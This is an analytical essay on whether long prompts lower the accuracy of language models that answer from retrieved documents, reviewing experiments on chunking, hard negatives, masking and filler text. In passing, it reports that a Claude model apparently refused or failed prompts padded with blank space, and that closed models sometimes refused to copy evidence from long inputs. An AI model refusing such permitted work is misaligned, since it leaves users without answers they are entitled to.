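# Testing Long-Context Robustness Before Relying on Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Long Documents

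## What happens between a long document and an answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks out passages from documents that look relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. This lets the model work from material it wasn't trained on, such as a company's own files. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), a paper on checking RAG answers against whole documents, names legal contracts, financial reports and scientific papers as typical material and describes document length as a practical obstacle.

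Suppose a company has a contract with the supplier that hosts its customer records. Including schedules, the contract is 150,000 tokens long, or around 100,000 words. Language models take in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Someone at the company asks how much the supplier could owe at most if it leaked customers' data. Clause 12, near the front, limits the supplier's liability to the last twelve months' fees. But Schedule 7, on data protection, comes some 120,000 tokens later and contains the sentence "Clause 12 does not apply to a breach of this Schedule," so there is no limit. Anyone who sees only clause 12 will wrongly answer twelve months' fees and cite the clause as support.

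Clause 12 and the sentence in Schedule 7 are the evidence, meaning the passages needed to answer the question correctly. They lie far apart, so the question has high evidence dispersion. All the other text consists of distractors. Most are harmless, but a clause limiting the customer's own liability looks a lot like evidence, and so does an insurance clause with a large sum in it. A hard negative is a distractor that resembles the evidence closely enough for a search program to rank it highly. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), a dataset for training search models, defines hard negatives more briefly as passages that appear relevant but are not.

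A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts in one call. The context length is the number it receives, counting instructions, passages and any earlier conversation. Many current models have a window big enough for the whole contract, but a company with thousands of contracts still needs a search step, and shorter prompts cost less.

### The steps, and what goes wrong at each

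*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) described a system in which a Document Retriever fetched five articles and a Document Reader looked for the answer in them. The part that selects passages is still called the retriever, and the reader is now the language model that answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG under that name, using Wikipedia cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words.

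Neither of these early readers ever faced a long input. Chen and colleagues' reader went through the paragraphs one at a time, and the system then compared the candidate answers. Lewis and colleagues' model worked from the question plus a single passage, and the system combined the results. In the simpler of their two versions,

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z), summed over the k best passages z,

where x is the question and y the answer. Each passage contributes in proportion to how relevant the retriever rates it. Pipelines today usually put all the chosen passages into one prompt, and that is how context length became a setting that somebody has to choose.

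The first step is chunking, in which software cuts the contract into pieces, often a few hundred tokens long. A cut can separate a sentence from the context that gives it meaning. Without its heading, for example, the sentence in Schedule 7 has no visible connection with data. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) report in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* that their system, when asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, missed the right chunk because that chunk said only "the country". Chunking can also remove an answer entirely. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs through a pipeline that discarded very short leftover chunks. Before any search took place, the pipeline had removed the answers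 to 23 questions when it used 80-token chunks and to 3 when it used 140-token chunks.

In the next step, embedding, a separate model turns each chunk into a list of numbers (384 of them in Muthyam's pipeline). Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A single list represents the whole chunk, so a chunk that covers several topics matches none of them well.

At the search step, the program converts the question into its own list of numbers. It compares this list with each chunk's list, typically by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the products, and returns the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. Clause 12 should score well here. The sentence in Schedule 7 mentions neither money nor customers and may well rank below hard negatives, because the program scores each chunk separately and ignores which chunks belong together. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*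 (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten chunks held at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions and all of them for 19%. The result covers one search method on news articles, and contracts may differ, but the liability question also needs information from separate chunks.

Many pipelines then rerank the candidate chunks. A slower model processes each chunk together with the question, reorders the chunks and drops those below a cut-off. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which of two defendants got the longer prison sentence. The search had found the chunk with the eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off, and the system named the defendant who got four years.

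Packing means fitting the surviving chunks into the prompt, which may involve cutting, merging or reordering them. Leung and colleagues do not treat it as a separate stage. Muthyam does, with good reason, because his prompt had room for about 452 tokens of passages and five chunks of 140 tokens come to 700. At that setting, the search returned a chunk from the right paragraph for 85% of questions, but the answer appeared in the final prompt for only 80%. Packing accounts for some of the gap. The rest may be cases where the search found the right paragraph but the wrong piece of it. Muthyam's reader was a small, old model with a very low input limit, so the size of the gap means little for current systems, but every pipeline has some limit on how much text it can give the model.

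Last, the reader answers. Even with both clauses in the prompt it can report the cap and miss the exception, or take its figure from the insurance clause. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, make the general point that having the answer somewhere in the context is necessary but not sufficient. The reader can also give a specific answer when the documents contain none, which is fabrication. (Leung and colleagues call that "abstention failure" and keep "fabricated content" for invented details in reply to questions the documents do answer.)

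Leung and colleagues used an automatic labeller to classify 832 wrong answers from their own system by the stage that caused the error. It assigned 239 to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to the reader. These figures are rough, since the labeller's choice of stage matched that of human annotators only 57.8% of the time. Of the 377 errors that people also classified, the labeller assigned 122 to the reader, while people assigned 93. The reader's share of errors in that system was therefore probably between a quarter and a third.

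These failures look identical from the outside. The pipeline can answer "At most twelve months' fees" because it lost Schedule 7 at any of the earlier steps, or because the reader had the relevant sentence in its prompt but didn't use it. Only in the second case can the reader's handling of long input be at fault. The two cases are still connected, because the obvious fix for a missing clause is to raise k, which lengthens the prompt. Leung and colleagues raised k and improved chunking, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. The number of errors their labeller attributed to the reader changed little, from 272 to 288.

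### Two meanings of "retrieval"

The literature uses "retrieval" for two different operations. In the title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper, it means a search program choosing passages for the prompt. Later in the paper, they plant two relevant sentences in a long text, count how often models cite each one, and call this retrieval too. In this case the text is already in the context, and the model has to locate the relevant sentences without a search program.

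A model with a near-perfect "long-context retrieval" score is good at locating text already in its context. The score doesn't measure whether the search program will put the sentence in Schedule 7 into the prompt. It is clearer to use "retrieval" only for the search program and to say that the model "locates" text in its context.

### Accuracy as a function of length

Context-length robustness is how little a reader's accuracy changes as the context grows while the question and the evidence stay the same. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, write it as a function. For n questions,

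Acc(L) = (1/n) · Σ 1[M(qᵢ, cᵢ(L)) = aᵢ].

M is the model, qᵢ a question, aᵢ its correct answer, and cᵢ(L) a context of L tokens that contains the evidence for that question. The bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so Acc(L) is simply the share of questions answered correctly at length L. Plotted against L, it gives the accuracy–length curve. The drop between a shorter length L1 and a longer length L2 is

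Δ(L1, L2) = Acc(L1) − Acc(L2).

Here are some invented numbers for a reader with a window of 200,000 tokens, on 200 questions of each kind:

| Context length (tokens) | Answer in one clause | Answer in two distant clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 16,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 64,000 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 128,000 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The reader answers 164 of 200 two-clause questions correctly at 4,000 tokens (82%) and 138 at 64,000 (69%), a drop of 13 percentage points. On one-clause questions, accuracy drops by 2 points over the same range.

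The drop is a net figure, so it can understate how many questions the reader newly gets wrong. The reader might have lost 36 questions and gained 10. The drop also depends on the two lengths chosen. In the two-clause column, almost all of the fall comes after 16,000 tokens, and a test that stopped there would have found a drop of 2 points. A robust reader can also be inaccurate. One that scores 0.40 at every length has a drop of zero but is too inaccurate to be useful.

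The advertised window of 200,000 tokens is the most text the model accepts, and it plays no part in this calculation. Effective context length is the longest context at which the model still meets a stated level of accuracy on a stated task. Both the task and the level change the number, so a figure quoted without them is close to meaningless. If the company requires an accuracy of 0.80, this model's effective length is 16,000 tokens for two-clause questions and at least 128,000 for one-clause questions. If it requires 0.90, the one-clause figure falls to 64,000, and two-clause questions have no effective length because the model falls short even at 4,000 tokens.

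### The claim

Dhara and Sheth argue that people who assess a model's reliability should explicitly test its robustness to context length, especially if the model will handle long documents or serve as the reader in a RAG system. They tested two models on two sets of questions, without a retriever, at lengths up to 2,048 tokens, which is less than a seventieth of the contract's length. Their claim goes well beyond these measurements, so it needs support from other evidence.

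The claim holds in the contract case only if accuracy falls as prompts get longer, even though the evidence is still in them. This has to happen in the model the company uses and at the prompt lengths its pipeline produces. A large drop in accuracy at 100,000 tokens is irrelevant to a system whose prompts never exceed 8,000.

To justify a separate test, the drop in accuracy must also be one that a team would miss or misread in ordinary testing. Teams usually test a RAG system by putting questions through the whole pipeline and counting right answers. If the test contracts are as long as the real ones and the prompts as full, that count already includes any loss from length, and a separate test adds only the cause. Knowing the cause may still help, because a team that blames the search for the reader model's mistake will raise k, the number of passages retrieved, and lower accuracy further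 if the model handles longer prompts much worse. But if the team would keep the same k and the same model whatever the test showed, there is little point in running it.

The claim is false, at least as a general rule, if current reader models stay as accurate across the prompt lengths that pipelines send them, or if testing the whole system catches the same failures and leads to the same repairs. Even if the danger is real, the test could miss it. If the harm comes mainly from hard negatives and hardly at all from the number of tokens, a length test that pads the prompt with unrelated text would give a good score to a reader that still picks the wrong liability clause out of a real contract.

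## Does accuracy fall when only the context gets longer?

The direct way to test whether length alone lowers accuracy is to keep a question and its evidence fixed, add other text, and check whether the model still answers correctly. Dhara and Sheth did this with contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used up to 30,000 tokens and tried to rule out every cause of lower accuracy except length. Accuracy fell in both experiments, but whether length caused the fall is much less clear and depends heavily on the model and the task.

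### Short contexts: SQuAD and HotpotQA

Dhara and Sheth took 200 questions from each of two datasets. In SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), the answer is a phrase in a single passage. HotpotQA questions are multi-hop, meaning they need facts from more than one document. For each question, they cut a window of up to 256 tokens around the correct answer and kept it in every prompt. They put filler in front of the window until the context reached the target length. The filler came in 128-token pieces from other questions in the same dataset, excluding any that contained the answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

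| Model | Questions | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 | 2.5 |

On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 fell from 115 right answers to 61, a drop far too large to be chance. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 got 13 fewer questions right and the smaller model got 5 fewer. With 200 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the smaller model's drop on SQuAD may be chance.

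The paper's text doesn't always match its results. Dhara and Sheth write in the abstract that accuracy fell nearly twice as much on HotpotQA as on SQuAD, but the drop was four times as large for GPT-4.1 and almost ten times as large for GPT-4.1-mini. They also write that GPT-4.1-mini had a slightly larger drop on HotpotQA than GPT-4.1. This is true as a share of its starting score (49% against 47%), but its drop in percentage points was smaller. These discrepancies don't affect the measurements, but the abstract understates the gap between the two datasets.

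The 256-token window is a bigger problem because it surrounds the answer, and a multi-hop question needs more than the passage containing the answer. Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. Anna Lind directed the film, according to one paragraph, and was born in Turku, according to another. The window will contain the sentence about Turku, but the paragraph about the film may fall outside it. If so, the model can still answer "Turku" at 256 tokens because the prompt contains no other birthplace. At 2,048 tokens, the filler probably contains several birthplaces, and nothing in the prompt connects Lind with the film. Accuracy would then drop because guessing got harder, not because the model is worse at combining facts in a long context.

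Some HotpotQA questions also have "yes" or "no" as their answer, and neither word needs to appear in the documents. When no window contained the answer, Dhara and Sheth used the earliest available stretch of text, which may contain no evidence. They don't report how often the window contained everything a question needed. Until someone checks this, the 27-point drop is weak support for the claim that longer contexts hurt multi-hop reasoning.

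The scoring also adds some doubt. Exact match counts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer after minor clean-up, so "in 1912" fails if the reference is "1912". GPT-4.1 scored only 63.5% on SQuAD when the context contained only the window around the answer, which suggests that exact match rejected many good answers. Such rejections lower the scores at every context length. They would also distort the measured drop in accuracy if the model words its answers differently in longer contexts, and the published percentages don't show whether it does.

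On the other hand, the design may understate the effect because the evidence always came last in the context, where models tend to use it well. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports that three open models used evidence best when it was in the final tenth of the context and poorly when it was near the beginning or middle.

### Does the evidence lose its share of attention?

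Dhara and Sheth offer a mathematical explanation for the fall. A language model of the usual kind works by attention: as it processes each token, it gives weights to the tokens before it, and those weights add up to 1. If every token got the same weight, evidence of |s| tokens in a context of L tokens would receive a share of

E[α(L)] ≈ |s| / L.

If the model has to pick out or combine evidence successfully k times, they suggest that its chance of answering correctly behaves like

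p(L) ∝ (|s| / L)ᵏ.

We can test this against the paper's own data. Going from 256 to 2,048 tokens cuts the evidence's share of the context from 1 to 1/8, so a one-step question should keep 1/8 of its accuracy and a two-step question 1/64. GPT-4.1 should therefore have fallen to about 8% on SQuAD and 1% on HotpotQA. It scored 57.0% and 30.5%, or about 90% and 53% of its accuracy at 256 tokens. To fit those results, k, the number of steps, would have to be roughly 0.05 for SQuAD and 0.3 for HotpotQA, and neither value makes sense as a number of steps.

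The formula also wrongly predicts that each doubling of the context reduces accuracy by the same proportion. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 kept 70% of its accuracy at the first doubling, 81% at the second and 92% at the third. Dhara and Sheth call the formula a null model and a crude approximation. It does predict that accuracy falls more on two-step questions than on one-step questions, but the missing evidence would have the same effect.

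The weak point is the assumption of equal weights. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, starts from the standard formula for attention, in which the evidence gets the share

a = eʳ / (eʳ + Σ eʳʲ),

where r is the score the model gives the evidence and the rⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. When all the scores are equal, this reduces to Dhara and Sheth's assumption. But training a model largely consists of teaching it to give relevant tokens higher scores, and small differences in score become large differences in weight. A single evidence token that scores 10 higher than everything else gets 99% of the attention among 250 other tokens and still gets 92% among 2,000.

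Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received in five small open models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that had to find a four-digit code in a longer text. The evidence's share of attention, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much accuracy the models lost, while context length accounted for only 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, and then got worse quickly. Liu didn't manipulate attention, so this is a correlation. Still, it supports a modest version of the dilution idea, in which losing attention does harm but the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much attention the evidence loses.

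### Longer contexts, with a check that the model can find the evidence

Du and colleagues built their test from problems that models handle well in short prompts. There were four kinds:

- VarSum lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and Du and colleagues included worked steps in the evidence.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.
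- HumanEval asks for a short program that fits a description.

They split each problem into evidence and question, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between them. They kept the evidence in one piece at the start to make it as easy as possible to find.

The researchers also checked that the model could locate the evidence. In separate runs, they told it to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted a single wrong character as a failure. For example, on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, copied 97.0% of the problems perfectly both with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

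Copying wasn't always this good. At 30,000 tokens, Llama copied 83% of the VarSum problems, and Mistral-7B, the other open model, copied 68.5% of the MMLU problems, down from 97.4%. "Perfect retrieval" in the title is an overstatement. But copying errors can't explain most of the losses. On VarSum, Llama's copying score fell by 17 points, while its accuracy fell by 85.

Copying shows that the text is available to the model, but not whether the model used it when it answered. The copying prompt names the headings of the sections to copy, so the model doesn't have to work out which sections are relevant. A model that can copy out Schedule 7 on request might still fail to consult it when someone asks about the supplier's liability.

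### Essays, blank space and masked tokens

Essays might distract the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. Then they moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, so that the evidence sat right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, which forces the model to give it zero attention. The table shows the loss in percentage points at 30,000 tokens. The starting scores come from the essay experiment and differ slightly in the other experiments.

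| Model and task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
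| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Every entry is a loss, and many are large. The entries are also noisy because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a few points between columns mean little. Mistral's GSM8K score without filler should be about the same in all four experiments, but it ranges from 64.2% to 70.6%. Llama lost 70 points on VarSum with 26,250 masked tokens but only 50 with 30,000.

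Moving the evidence next to the question greatly reduced the loss in several rows. Llama's loss on VarSum fell from 48 points to 20, and Mistral's on GSM8K fell from 30 to 8. So part of the loss comes from the distance between the evidence and the question, not from the total length. Losses of 7 to 20 points remain even with the distance fixed, which is Du and colleagues' best evidence that length itself lowers accuracy. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of company filings, has a design that would separate the two effects more cleanly. It fixes the context at 32,000 or 128,000 tokens and moves the same filler around, so that only the distance changes.

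That evidence depends on whitespace being harmless, and Liu's results suggest it isn't. In Liu's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU questions without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text such as random words or a repeated sentence, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. The larger drop may occur because thousands of blank tokens are a strange input for a model. This result comes from one small model at one length, and the whitespace effect was absent at 2,048 tokens, but it is a good reason to distrust whitespace as a stand-in for length.

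### Why masking leaves only distance

The masked condition seems the most convincing. If the model can't attend to the filler, it computes its answer from the same tokens as in the short prompt, and only the position numbers change. For example, if the evidence ends at position 300 and 30,000 masked tokens follow, the question starts at position 30,301.

Llama and Mistral represent position with a method called rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. In the form that *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) uses, the score is a sum of terms. The content of the two tokens sets the size of each term, and the distance m between them rotates it:

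score(m) = Re Σ zₙ · e^(i·m·ωₙ).

Here zₙ comes from the content, ωₙ is a fixed speed of rotation, and Re takes the real part. The same pair of tokens therefore gets a different score at a distance of 50 than at 30,000. Masking increases the distance between the evidence and the question but leaves distances within each unchanged, so the increase must have caused the loss of accuracy.

It is unclear whether the masking result applies to ordinary long prompts, where 30,000 positions contain 30,000 visible tokens. Models don't encounter huge empty gaps during training, and Liu argues that this is why masking hurts. The table gives some support for this explanation. Llama lost 19.6 points on GSM8K with masked filler and 7.0 with visible whitespace, and 50.0 against 31.7 on HumanEval. If masking only removed distraction, it should do no more harm than whitespace.

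Liu repeated the masking experiment on two other models and also found a drop, of 11 to 18 points on MMLU with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu then compared masked filler with the same filler left visible, which Du and colleagues had not done. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a four-digit code among 32,000 tokens, it scored 96% to 99% with the neutral filler visible and 48% to 54% with it masked. If length caused the drop, the visible filler should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

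This undermines masking as a way to measure the effect of length. Length could still lower accuracy on Du and colleagues' tasks, most of which require reasoning, unlike finding a code. Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning, and has no results for MMLU with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens.

### The larger models lost much less

Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model, with whitespace between the evidence and the question. On VarSum, where Llama lost 48 points and Mistral 28, GPT-4o and Gemini got every answer right at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K. Gemini lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Its loss on HumanEval was larger at 7,500 tokens, at 11.0 points.

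The Claude results need more caution. Du and colleagues label the model 3.5 in the table and 3.7 in the text. Its rows for VarSum and HumanEval are also identical at all four lengths. The figures fit HumanEval, which has 164 problems, but not VarSum, where every other result in the paper is a whole percentage. The VarSum row is probably a copying mistake, and Claude's real VarSum results are unknown.

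On MMLU, Claude's accuracy reportedly fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A score that low probably means the model failed to pick an option, perhaps because it refused a prompt full of blank space or replied in a form the scoring program rejected. Du and colleagues mention that closed models sometimes refused to copy out evidence from long inputs. The 67.6-point drop shouldn't count as a loss of reasoning ability unless someone reads the actual answers.

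For the same reason, there is no copying check for any of the three closed models, and Du and colleagues didn't run them with essays or masking either. In the abstract, they report losses of 13.9% to 85% for experiments on five models. That range roughly describes Llama and Mistral but is badly misleading about GPT-4o and Gemini.

### Copying the evidence first

If a long context lowers accuracy even when the model can find the evidence, the obvious remedy is to have the model answer from a fresh, short prompt. Du and colleagues tested this with two calls. In the first, the model reads the full context and copies out the relevant parts. In the second, it sees only the question and the copied text.

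For Mistral on GSM8K with essay filler, this method raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% at 26,250 tokens. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so a few points of the gain are unrelated to length.

GPT-4o was tested on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark. RULER builds these tasks from SQuAD and HotpotQA by mixing the relevant documents with others.

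| GPT-4o | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions, direct | 90.4 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 2.2 |
| SQuAD questions, copy first | 92.2 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 4.0 |
| HotpotQA questions, direct | 71.2 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA questions, copy first | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.4 | 7.8 |

Du and colleagues present the gains, which reach 4 points, as support for the remedy. But copying first barely changes the size of the drop on HotpotQA questions, which is 7.8 points with it and 8.0 without. The prompt in the second call is short at every length, so the drop that remains at 128,000 tokens must come from the first call, where GPT-4o chooses which documents to copy. For this model, most of the decline seems to come from picking out the right documents in a long context and little from reasoning with a lot of other text in the prompt, which is nearly the reverse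 of the paper's main claim.

In the direct tests, GPT-4o lost 8 points on HotpotQA questions when the context grew 32-fold. In Dhara and Sheth's test, GPT-4.1 lost 27 points when the context grew only eightfold. The models and set-ups differ, but a gap this large makes it more likely that missing evidence inflated Dhara and Sheth's figure.

The remedy works only if the model copies the right things. Du and colleagues left Llama and Mistral out of the RULER results because copying failures made those models less accurate than when they answered directly. The remedy also needs a second call to the model.

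Later work has tried versions that keep the full context. *ReContext* (2026) uses the model's internal signals to select evidence, then repeats that evidence before the answer. It reports consistent gains for three models on eight datasets with 128,000-token contexts, but the method slows answers and requires access to the model's internals. Banerjee and colleagues told models to cite the lines that supported their answers. On a difficult test of locating facts in books, several Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points at lengths between 300,000 and 900,000 characters, but one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, gained nothing. Neither method shortens the context, so total length alone can't have caused the losses they recover.

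### Newer models

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. It put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, marked as old data, in front of a self-contained problem. Du and colleagues had no such condition, in which the added text is ordinary and visible, the whole problem comes at the end, and the model has nothing to search for. The problems were 400 olympiad-level mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions (the GPQA-Diamond set).

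| Model | Mathematics, alone → after filler (%) | Science, alone → after filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | 89.6 → 89.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 84.1 → 82.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 81.6 → 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 85.1 → 82.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 78.3 → 57.6 |

Gemini's small loss on mathematics could be chance, but the losses for gpt-oss-120b could not, and most of the other results also show losses. All five models write out their reasoning before they answer, and all wrote less of it after the filler. On mathematics, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from about 24,000 tokens to 12,000. Rodionov and colleagues found that, after the filler, models double-checked less once they had a candidate answer. When they gave Gemma the same initial reasoning and told it to check its work again, it reached 68.3% with the Shakespeare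 filler still in the prompt and 71.8% with it removed.

The content of the filler seems to have mattered little. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B scored within half a point of their earlier results. On an easier set of problems, even a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen's reasoning by 18%, and longer filler shortened it by about half.

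Olympiad problems differ greatly from contracts, and results on simpler reading tasks are mixed. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that, with the evidence present, accuracy in checking claims generally fell as the context grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, but two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 and partly recovered at 8,000. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many small items to process in one prompt and found broadly similar success rates when irrelevant sentences more than doubled the context. In a two-fact test by Banerjee and colleagues, with filler that looked nothing like the evidence, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at lengths up to a million characters.

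There is good evidence that length itself hurts some models on problems that take sustained reasoning. The evidence is strongest for gpt-oss-120b and weaker for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose results rest on whitespace and masking. For GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3 Flash, the effect is small or absent in most of these tests. The liability question requires little reasoning beyond finding two clauses and combining them. For questions like this, no experiment shows a large loss that only length could explain.

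## Is the problem length, or what the extra text contains?

Adding text to a prompt increases both its length and its content. In the contract, another 50,000 tokens of schedules would contain more sums of money and more sentences about who is liable for what, any of which could be mistaken for the answer. Du and colleagues tried to add length without content by using whitespace and masking, but both methods had side effects. Other researchers have instead changed what the text contains and measured how much accuracy changes.

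### Wording, near-answers and sentence order

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) reports experiments on 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The three researchers work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in long prompts looking unreliable, though they published their code. Most of their results are charts, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

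The basic task was to find one sentence planted in a long text, tested at eight text lengths and eleven positions. One experiment used eight versions of the planted sentence for the same question, some close to the question's wording and some far from it, as measured by comparing embeddings. In short prompts, the stronger models found even the versions least like the question. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those versions than for the similar ones. The exception in Schedule 7 resembles the harder versions, because "Clause 12 does not apply to a breach of this Schedule" shares almost no words with a question about leaked customer data. A test that uses only evidence phrased like the question would miss this faster drop in accuracy.

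In another experiment, Hong and colleagues asked models what the best writing advice from a college classmate was, and added sentences to the text that nearly answered the question, such as a tip from a college professor. They reserve the word "distractor" for such sentences, which are hard negatives. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The same number of distractors lowered accuracy more in longer texts, so length and content seem to worsen each other's effects. When the models failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one.

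In the cleanest comparison, Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which kept the words and length the same but destroyed the flow of ideas. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text, even though one might expect the planted sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Nobody has a good explanation yet, but token count can't account for the difference in accuracy, because both texts had the same number of tokens.

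Results were less consistent when the researchers varied how similar the planted sentence was to the surrounding text. In a collection of essays, models found sentences about search technology more easily than sentences about writing, a common topic of the essays. In a collection of scientific papers, the planted sentence's topic made almost no difference, even though the two topics differed more in their similarity to the surrounding text.

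Hong and colleagues argue that input size is the main cause of the declines they saw, because the question and evidence stayed fixed while irrelevant text grew. I don't think that conclusion follows from the design.

The researchers wrote the planted sentences to match one of the most common topics in the text, so each added essay probably contained more writing advice. They checked that the text held no other correct answer, but they did not remove near-answers, which are passages that resemble the answer but are wrong. Their test on chat histories has the same problem. Every model answered better from about 300 relevant tokens than from the full 113,000, but the full histories contained near-answers as well as more text, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to length.

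### Swapping passages at a fixed length

Repantis and colleagues tested the effect of content separately by keeping length constant. Each prompt had 20 passages of 50 words from SQuAD, about 1,500 tokens in all, and one passage contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 passages, the distractors, were the ones that BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, ranked highest for the question. In the easier version, they kept four of those and replaced the other 15 with passages from far down the ranking. They removed any distractor that contained the answer. The table gives exact-match scores for two small open models.

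| Prompt | Phi-2 (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence passage alone | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| Evidence and 19 hard negatives | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| Evidence, 4 hard negatives, 15 low-ranked passages | 30.5 | 26.5 |

Adding the 19 hard negatives to the evidence lowered Phi-2's score by 28 points, and the swap recovered 6 of them, or about 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 1 to 11 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 40%. Qwen's gain of 4.5 points could be due to chance. When scoring gives partial credit for overlapping words, both models recovered a little under a quarter of the loss, and those gains are more certain.

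So hard negatives do harm that length can't explain, but most of the loss remained after the swap. Length may account for some of it, since both 20-passage prompts are many times longer than the evidence alone. The four remaining hard negatives may also contribute, as may the low-ranked SQuAD passages, which are full of names and dates, some of which will fit the question. The evidence also moved to a random position among the 20 passages, which may have had an effect.

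The starting score is also suspiciously high. The 50-word evidence passage was centred on the answer where possible, which makes guessing easy when there is nothing else to read, as in Dhara and Sheth's shortest prompts. With 80-word passages, Qwen scored 31.0% on the evidence alone and 29.5% with 19 hard negatives, and the swap recovered no points. Qwen scored 7.5 points higher on this prompt with hard negatives than on the 50-word version, even though the prompt was longer. Much of the 28-point loss may therefore come from how the researchers cut the evidence. The experiment lacked two prompts that would have narrowed down the causes, one with 19 low-ranked passages and one with neutral filler.

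### How competing passages could add up

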